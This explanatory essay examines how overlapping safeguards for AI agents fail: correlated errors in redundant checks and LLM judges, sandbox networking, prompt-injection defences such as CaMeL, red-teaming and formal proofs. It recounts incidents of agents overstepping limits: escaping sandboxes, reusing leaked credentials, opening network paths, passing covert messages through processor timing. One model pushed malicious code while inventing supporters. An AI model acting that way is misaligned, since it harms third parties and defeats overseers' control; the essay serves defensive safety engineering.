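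Similar blind spots have the same effect even when nothing breaks. Suppose both checks catch the 80% of dangerous actions that are easy to recognise, and each misses half of the remaining 20%. Each check then misses 10% overall. Even if the two checks miss hard cases independently of each other, 5% of dangerous actions get past both.

An adversary looks for dangerous actions that both checks miss. If 1% of dangerous actions get past both, an adversary who knows which ones can succeed every time. An adversary who has to guess needs about 100 attempts, compared with ten against a single check that misses 10%. A second check therefore makes the search longer, but it stops the adversary only if no harmful action gets past both.

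### Programs written separately

In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program to the same specification. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method's promised reliability depends on the teams making different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the answers with those of another program that had already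 gone through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs failed independently at those rates, two or more would be expected to fail on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults involved more than one program, and the common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all affected programs from both universities. For example, the programs had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line. More than one programmer remembered only one of these cases. People who have no contact with each other can still make the same mistake if the same part of a problem is hard for everyone.

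Some advocates of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing them of misdescribing the work. The experiment had tested one small problem, and Knight and Leveson had concluded only that the method may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it never works.

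Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. Using five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages, they obtained 48 programs that passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected. Using different languages did not prevent this. Of 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs computed the circle through three points, but the specification required the smallest circle containing them, which is not always the same circle.

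Redundancy still greatly reduced failures on random inputs. Single programs failed 387 times per million inputs on average, while majority votes among three failed 131 times. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group of three failed 419 times. Voting removes a fault that only one of the three programs has, but not one that two of them share, so an adversary who could choose the inputs would use the ones on which two programs fail.

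Testing also can't confirm the extremely low failure rates calculated by multiplying the failure rates of separate layers. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming failures are independent at the level of reliability such software needs. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10 billion cases takes about 30 billion tests without a failure, or 950 years at one test a second.

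### Language models as checks

Operators often use one language model to check another, or several to check the same thing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected by chance. This rate was higher for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

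Correlated errors limit what a panel of models can add. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. The measured correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation would not raise this above 2.6.

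All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of those items may have been debatable, since people also disagreed about many of them. But the panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, so the other eight judges added almost no accuracy.

A majority vote of several models can be less accurate than the best of them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but the vote often went to a wrong answer that several models shared.

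Comparing checks two at a time can understate how often they all fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. An operator with five checks therefore has to count how often all five miss the same case.

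These studies tested models on questions, whereas *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested checks on agents' actions, including 560 that a check should block.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Predicted joint misses | Measured joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The fixed rules were 174 text patterns, which do not use a language model. Pairing judges from different companies gave no clear advantage. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found something similar in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, when they read models' judgements of factual claims from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted only fell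 from 9.8% to 8.9%. That share also depended on how often each model erred, which changing families did not reduce.

Yang's results suggest that combining different kinds of check helps more than combining different brands of the same kind. But each check also has to be effective. The rules missed 52.9% of a set of cloud and infrastructure actions that they did not target. Adding rules for cloud systems reduced the rule layer's overall miss rate by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that groups of three judges had missed. On another team's collection, where every check missed most of the dangerous code, the rules and the judges overlapped much more in what they missed.

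Nobody in Yang's study adapted the actions to get past the checks, and Yang warns against treating the results as evidence of protection from someone who does. An attacker who knows the 174 patterns can write an action that matches none of them, leaving only the judge to catch it.

### What a person adds to a classifier

Anthropic's approval study allows the same calculation for a person and a classifier, because 1,053 testers and the auto mode classifier judged the same dangerous commands. The table is calculated from the counts Anthropic published.

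| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier missed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers refused 13.6% of all commands but only 5% of the 116 that the classifier missed. They missed 110 of those 116, compared with about 100 if their misses had been independent of the classifier's. If each tester's command counts as a separate case, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. The evidence is weaker if many testers saw the same command, and Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. Plausibly, the commands the classifier missed looked less dangerous, so people missed them too.

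Together, the tester and the classifier missed 10.4% of the commands, compared with 11.0% for the classifier alone. The improvement was small mainly because testers rarely refused anything. Even if their errors had been fully independent of the classifier's, they would have caught only 16 of its 116 misses. A reviewer who independently refused 80% of dangerous commands would have caught about 93.

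The 5% rate is more useful than the 13.6% rate for deciding whether to add a human reviewer to this classifier, because a second check only matters when the first one fails. An operator can measure the 5% rate directly by running the second check on cases the first one missed.

The 10.4% is calculated from Anthropic's published figures, and no adversary chose the commands. An adversary would try to send commands like the 110 that both missed, so the 10.4% is weak evidence of how the combination would perform under attack.

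### Fewer attempts and stronger boundaries

Some safeguards make a model less likely to attempt something harmful, while a security boundary blocks the attempt. The instructions and harness from OpenAI's coding product only make attempts less likely. In preliminary tests, they cut attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold, but OpenAI does not give the rate before the reduction. The table is based on the assumptions that this initial rate was one run in 100 and that runs are independent.

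| Runs | Average attempts before | Average attempts after | Chance of at least one attempt after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 | nearly 100% |

The reduction nearly eliminates the problem for someone who runs an agent 100 times, but not for a large developer. OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident covered millions of runs, and at the reduced rate each million would still contain about 100 attempts.

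One successful attempt may be enough if agents can share what they find. On 10 July 2026, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that they gave write access, and posted them on the agents' message board. Every other agent on the board could then use them without searching. When agents can share findings this way, the chance of at least one success matters more than the average success rate.

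The runs also share the same instructions and harness, so either could be a common cause of failure. If a type of task leads models to disregard the instructions, or if the harness drops them from a long conversation, the rate may rise in thousands of runs at once. A hostile user can look for such tasks. OpenAI's hundredfold figure comes from tests in which nobody was trying to make the instructions fail.

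Instructions that reduce the number of attempted breaches leave every other safeguard with fewer to stop. Suppose a boundary stops 99.9% of attempts. On average, 10,000 attempts produce ten breaches, while 100 attempts produce 0.1. The improvement is smaller if the instructions mainly prevent casual attempts and leave the most determined ones. If the remaining 100 attempts were ten times as likely to succeed, they would produce one breach on average, which is still far fewer than ten.

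Fewer attempts also mean fewer alerts, so staff can investigate each one more thoroughly. If agents search for flaws less often, the operator has more time to find and fix them first. An operator should therefore count the reduction in attempts when estimating how often a boundary will face one. The reduction does not change the chance that the boundary stops a given attempt, so it does not justify building a weaker boundary.

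### Evidence of independence

OpenAI concluded from the incident that each security objective needs "multiple, overlapping, and independent" controls to prevent, detect and limit attacks. Controls overlap if an attacker has to get past more than one of them. They are independent if whatever defeats one does not also help defeat the next.

OpenAI's safeguards in July did not overlap enough, because agents that went through the package service never had to defeat the block on direct connections. When an attacker can choose between routes, each route adds to the risk. If each of two routes has an independent 1% chance of containing a usable flaw, the chance that at least one is open is about 2%. If both controls are on a single route, the attacker needs a usable flaw in each, and the chance of that is 0.01%.

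OpenAI now puts high-risk code behind two network controls, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding cluster of machines. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing supporting services that could provide a way around them. The controls overlap as a result, but how independent they are depends on what they have in common.

| What to keep separate | How sharing it can defeat both controls | Evidence of separation |
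|---|---|---|
| Credentials | One stolen password lets an attacker change both | Full access to one control gives no access to the other |
| Operators | One person's mistake switches both off | Different people must approve changes to each |
| Code | One flaw opens both | The controls have no critical software in common |
| Causes of failure | Both miss the same cases | Tests on the same dangerous cases find few joint misses |

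An operator can check the first three rows by inspecting the system. For example, they could give a tester administrator rights over one control and see whether the tester can change the other. OpenAI's package service, with its shared credential, would have done badly on the first row. Two containers on one machine share a kernel, and two AI judges may run on the same model under different names.

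The last row is harder to establish. Knight and Leveson's programs had different authors and code but still failed together, so operators have to inspect the design and also measure joint failures, which takes many cases. Seven of Yang's 560 actions got past both the rules and the judge, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.6%. That range includes the predicted 1.4%, but also rates nearly twice as high. Yang therefore reports no correlation between the rules and the judges, but doesn't claim to have established independence.

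Using AI to build and test the controls can introduce another shared cause of failure. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that if the same kind of model writes software, defends it and tests it, some defects may be hard to see at every stage. OpenAI plans to have its own models regularly test the security of its research systems. This helps when the likely adversary is one of those models, because a tester with similar habits will tend to look for the same flaws. But such a tester may overlook flaws that a person or a different kind of model would find.

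## Safeguards designed for an adversary and how they are tested

A safeguard designed for an adversary has to work no matter what the model is trying to do. The model's good judgement is not a substitute, as a test at AISI in July 2026 showed. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, got stuck on a hacking exercise and submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project on the code-sharing site GitHub. It also invented people who urged the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and the run eventually timed out.

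AISI later replayed the situation in simulations, according to 机器之心's *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026), an article from a Chinese AI news outlet. The model almost always attacked when it was mid-task, even when AISI made it clearer that the target was a real person with no part in the test. In separate runs, AISI only described the behaviour and asked the model about it. The clearer the description, the more often the model agreed that the behaviour was harmful and out of bounds. Anthropic says its newer models attack less often in such replays, though AISI warns that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

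AISI had deliberately allowed internet access for the exercise. Without that access, the model could not have submitted anything to GitHub, even if it had tried.

### Withheld access and blocked connections

Least privilege means giving each program or person only the access the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder, who set out the principle in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), justified it mainly as a way to limit damage from accidents and errors. It also works against an adversary, because an agent can't use a password it doesn't have.

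Withholding a credential from an agent works only if nobody else has left a copy where the agent can find it. OpenAI never gave its agents the 14 Hugging Face credentials that one of them found in a public dataset. Short-lived credentials reduce this risk because an old copy soon stops working. If an agent needs access to a database for ten minutes a day, a permanent credential is usable for 144 times as long as necessary.

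Least privilege also can't prevent harm that an agent does with access it needs. An email assistant has to read messages from strangers, may need the user's private files to answer them, and has to send replies. Willison calls this combination of untrusted text, private data and a way to send information out the "lethal trifecta", because an attacker can steal the data by planting instructions in the text. Removing any one of these prevents that kind of theft. For example, the assistant could write drafts for the user to send, though this takes the user some time.

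Default-deny networking applies least privilege to connections by blocking every destination except those on a list. An operator can examine five permitted addresses one by one, but could never list every site that an agent might misuse. A list of forbidden sites may still seem adequate for years if only accidents test it, because a faulty program seldom tries an address that the list omits.

OpenAI described a default-deny policy of this kind, with a short list of permitted connections, in an earlier post about its research systems. In July, its network controls blocked an agent's direct connection, but the package service was a permitted destination and could reach the internet. An operator therefore has to check what each permitted destination can connect to. If an agent can reach five services and each can contact ten others, the operator has up to 55 destinations to examine.

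The agent must also be unable to change the list. On 19 July, after agents gained control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems, they created public load balancers, which accept traffic from the internet and pass it to machines inside. OpenAI says this potentially exposed a limited part of its internal infrastructure. It helps to enforce the block both in the sandbox and on the surrounding network. An agent that takes over its sandbox may be able to switch off the controls there, but it still faces the network controls, provided that it can't reconfigure those too. Data can also leave over a permitted connection, and caps on outbound traffic help limit this.

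### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

Prompt injection works because, as CAISI explains, agents generally combine their developer's instructions and the material they read into a single input. Developers can train a model to ignore planted instructions, but it will sometimes follow them anyway. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) instead presents CaMeL, a system that determines which steps the agent will take before any model reads untrusted text.

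Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the plumber's latest invoice. One model, which sees only this request, writes a short program that finds the plumber's newest email, extracts the amount and the account number, and makes the payment. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the two values. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and records where each value came from. Before making the payment, it checks a policy, which might allow payments only to accounts the user has already saved.

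If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's mail to a stranger, the instruction has no effect, because the program has no step that forwards mail and the second model can't add one. The email can still contain a false account number, but the interpreter records that the number came from an email, so it can refuse the payment or ask the user.

CaMeL makes an agent somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks that CAISI also used, an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with security guarantees, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. CaMeL is poorly suited to requests such as "do whatever this email asks", where the steps depend on the untrusted text. Somebody also has to write the policies, and a policy that keeps asking the user for confirmation brings back the problems of approval prompts. CaMeL also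 does not prevent a dishonest email from producing a misleading summary, which can do harm even if the agent takes no further action.

CaMeL also relies on the model that writes the program. If that model pursues a goal its operators did not intend, only the interpreter's policies restrain it, so CaMeL mainly defends against people who plant instructions.

Later systems vary the idea. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa and colleagues at Microsoft label each piece of data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is, and ordinary software checks the labels before the agent acts. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster and colleagues, 2026) deals with agents that operate a graphical interface. These agents normally look at the screen after every click, which makes it hard to plan ahead, so the planner writes out in advance what to do for each screen that might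 appear. A hostile page can't add steps to this plan, but it may trick the agent into following the wrong branch, so the system needs further checks. The system retained at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

### The environment OpenAI rebuilt

OpenAI made some repairs to its research environment in early July 2026 and began much larger changes on 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. The table lists the main changes, the failures they address, and how far each change had progressed by the end of August.

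| Failure | Change | Progress by late August |
|---|---|---|
| The package service gave agents a route to the internet | Remove it and close other indirect routes | Service removed; OpenAI was still isolating, restricting or replacing others |
| Agents escaped containers | Run untrusted code in virtual machines | Required, but many jobs had not yet moved |
| Agents created new network connections | Stop workloads from changing their own network limits, and add independent firewalls | New public load balancers blocked in July; OpenAI was still narrowing outbound access |
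| Agents used shared and overly powerful credentials | Remove shared credentials and reduce permanent permissions | Shared credential removed from new jobs in early July; fewer permanent permissions by mid-August |
| Staff took hours to stop the evaluation | Build tools that find and stop related jobs | In development |
| Agents found flaws before OpenAI did | Have OpenAI's own models attack the environment regularly | First tests under way; continuous testing in development |

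OpenAI's technical report of 26 August lists all of these under the heading "Changes made", including tools that OpenAI said it was still developing.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the rule on virtual machines covers both code that a model has written and software that a model could compromise through its outputs. One example is a program that opens files an agent has produced. The program may be well tested and come from a trusted supplier, but the agent chooses its input.

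These changes delayed training and required more computing power. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On 18 August, many jobs involving Astra, its next major model, were still waiting to move to the new environment. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. The company restarted its largest training run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

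About three weeks later, on 20 September, an agent got out again. An internal research model was doing an ordinary training task that involved identifying a person from clues in a blog. When its searches failed, it contacted an outside chatbot through a gap in the filtering of domain-name lookups, which computers use to find each other's addresses. Nobody had asked it to test the network. Like the package service, name lookup was a supporting service that gave a way around the main block.

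Monitoring had improved since July. The system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a human reviewer responded about three minutes later. But the automatic stop failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually, as Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) also reported. That is less than half the time staff took to begin stopping the evaluation on 19 July, but five times the 30 minutes that OpenAI now gives its staff to rule out a false alarm. Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026) noted that US lawmakers were already calling for AI "kill switches".

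OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again and resumed on 1 October. On 23 October, it announced that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). The models now practise browsing and searching on stored copies of web pages. In August, OpenAI still planned to let some research jobs fetch live pages after individual review. The new rule is simpler to enforce because no training task needs an exception.

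The training machines still have some outside connections, which OpenAI needs to operate and monitor its experiments, so the boundary must keep agents away from those connections. Training on stored pages also creates a reliability problem, because a task that depends on a missing page becomes impossible. OpenAI has to manage this problem because impossible tasks were one reason its agents had learned to probe their surroundings. *Managing frontier AI risk*, an OpenAI overview from 18 November, still lists sandboxes as the main safeguard during research, with alignment tests and close monitoring once staff start using a model internally.

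### Random faults and adaptive attackers

Engineers test reliability by fault injection, deliberately breaking parts of a system to see whether the rest keeps working. They may switch off a server, delay messages or fill a disk. Netflix popularized the method with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down the company's servers at random. If a system survives a representative set of random failures, it will probably survive the next random failure.

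Testing with random faults is a poor way to find a weakness that only an adversary would look for. Suppose a boundary fails for only one of a million possible combinations of settings. A test of 10,000 random combinations has a 1% chance of finding it. An adversary who understands the system well enough to narrow the search to 1,000 combinations that include the failing one will find it in at most 1,000 tries.

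Security boundaries still need fault injection because they contain parts that can simply break, such as the automatic stop that failed in September. An operator can regularly set off a false alarm and check that the run ends. If a stop fails at random 10% of the time, 30 such drills have only a 4% chance of missing the fault.

Adversarial testing lets the tester study the system, learn from failed attempts and choose what to try next. Testers who do this for the system's owner are usually called a red team. The choice of test can greatly affect the result. In CAISI's January 2025 experiment on prompt injection, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than the previous version, and the best of those attacks succeeded only 11% of the time. CAISI and AISI then developed new attacks specifically for the upgraded model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of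 the time.

The red team developed its attacks on a random selection of tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office and measured them on tasks it had held back. The held-back tasks matter because an attack may depend on some detail of the tasks it was developed on. The new attacks also worked in the travel, messaging and banking environments, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the particular agent. The model is long out of date, and the figures don't describe current models. But the 11% success rate had looked like evidence of progress, and an attacker willing to do some development work could succeed more than seven times as often.

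Gray Swan's contest, described earlier, provides more recent evidence. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post about the results, CAISI reports that attacks developed against the more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A developer who tests a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones will therefore tend to overestimate its resistance. CAISI also found that more capable models were not consistently harder to attack.

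AI models can now do this kind of testing themselves. After the September incident, OpenAI had its strongest models attack the rebuilt environment, using hundreds of billions of tokens. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. In one experiment, agents in separate virtual machines, with no network and no shared writable files, exchanged a test message through shared processor hardware.

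OpenAI gave the agents considerable help in most of the communication tests, as 机器之心 points out. It usually told them which direction the message should go or how to encode it. In one test it gave them only a broad list of possible weaknesses, and they worked out the rest. Most of the channels were slow and hard to use. The results show that agents can communicate this way when asked, which is what a designer of the boundary needs to know. They don't show how often agents would try it on their own.

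Two outside testers, METR and Redwood Research, inspected OpenAI's internal monitors in July and August and reported in October that flaws could have let hundreds of recent actions escape review. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected safeguards in its products, but the testers did not check the fixes.

Red-teaming is useful mainly if a bad result can delay the work. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and says it will be hard to match that rigor for AI models. It has since made large-scale red-teaming part of the case for future training runs.

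### What a formal proof adds

Even a very good red team tries only some of the possible inputs. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible inputs, and testing a billion of them a second would take about 10²² years. A formal proof covers every input by showing, from the program's code and some stated assumptions, that the program always has a certain property. A small, separate program checks each step of the proof.

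A proof that rules out a type of failure is especially valuable against an adversary, who looks for the rare input that the testers missed. Repeated attempts don't help the adversary cause that type of failure.

Proofs of this kind have usually taken too much work to be practical for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. AI models that can write proofs should reduce the work required.

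A proof covers only the property proved. Suppose a proof shows that a program for opening image files can't crash with a memory error on any file up to one megabyte. That proof doesn't cover larger files or a version of the program that opens several files at once. An operator can address the size limit by rejecting larger files before they reach the program.

Choosing the right property to prove is harder. OpenAI's package service let agents leave messages for each other without any bug, because storing files was part of its job. Proving that the service worked exactly as specified would therefore not have prevented the messages. The property needed was that one agent's actions could never affect what another agent saw. The service did not have that property, so an attempt to prove it would have failed. Such a failure is also useful if it happens before anyone relies on the service as a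 boundary.

Proofs also depend on their assumptions. A proof about which memory a program can read usually doesn't cover how long each read takes, and OpenAI's red-teaming agents communicated through such timing differences. Proofs are therefore most useful for small components with a clear job, such as an interpreter that enforces policies or a program that reads untrusted files. In 1972, Anderson wanted the reference monitor to be small for the same reason.

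### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act treats accidents and attacks as separate problems. Paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings, and suggests redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve this. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who try to change how a system behaves by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, developers must guard against threats such as tampered training data and inputs designed to make the model err.

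Paragraph 5 does not mention redundancy. Installing three copies of a component helps address paragraph 4, but an attack that works on one copy will probably work on all three.

The two paragraphs fit faults and outside attackers better than they fit a model that works around its restrictions. Such a model is not a third party, and although its behaviour might count as an error or inconsistency under paragraph 4, redundancy would do little to contain it. The duty of human oversight in Article 14 may apply more directly.

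Article 15 is in the same group of duties as Article 14 and has the same postponed start dates, the first in December 2027.

### Whether stronger boundaries are enough

In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (September 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, calls it a "losing battle" to concentrate only on securing test environments. She argues that a developer can strengthen its sandboxes, but its agents will be much more capable six months later, and if they still want to cheat, they will look hard for any remaining holes. She wants common standards, enforced on every developer, for training models that don't want to cheat.

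OpenAI partly agrees. In September it wrote that its monitoring could not replace good alignment as models became more capable, and it reported some progress on alignment. It built simulated tests from the hardest ExploitGym tasks and included tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI doesn't say how many tests it ran, so it is hard to tell how low Astra's true rate is. The tests also resembled a publicly known incident, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere.

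The difficulty of measuring alignment is also the best reason to keep improving boundaries, because a boundary doesn't depend on anyone having noticed a mistake in training. OpenAI's training had rewarded its agents for probing their environment, and OpenAI didn't recognise how serious this was until after the attack.

Much of the disagreement is about whether defenders can find flaws faster than agents do. More capable models help both sides, since they can attack a sandbox but also test it and write proofs about its components. The defender has the harder task, because one missed flaw may be enough for an attack to succeed. Suppose an operator has a 90% chance of finding each flaw before an agent does. The chance of finding them all in time is 12% if the environment has 20 flaws and 59% if it has five. Removing a service, with all the flaws it may contain, can therefore help more than searching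 it more thoroughly. Training models on stored web pages is one such change. This approach works best where agents need few connections, but customers often want agents that can use the live internet and their own accounts.
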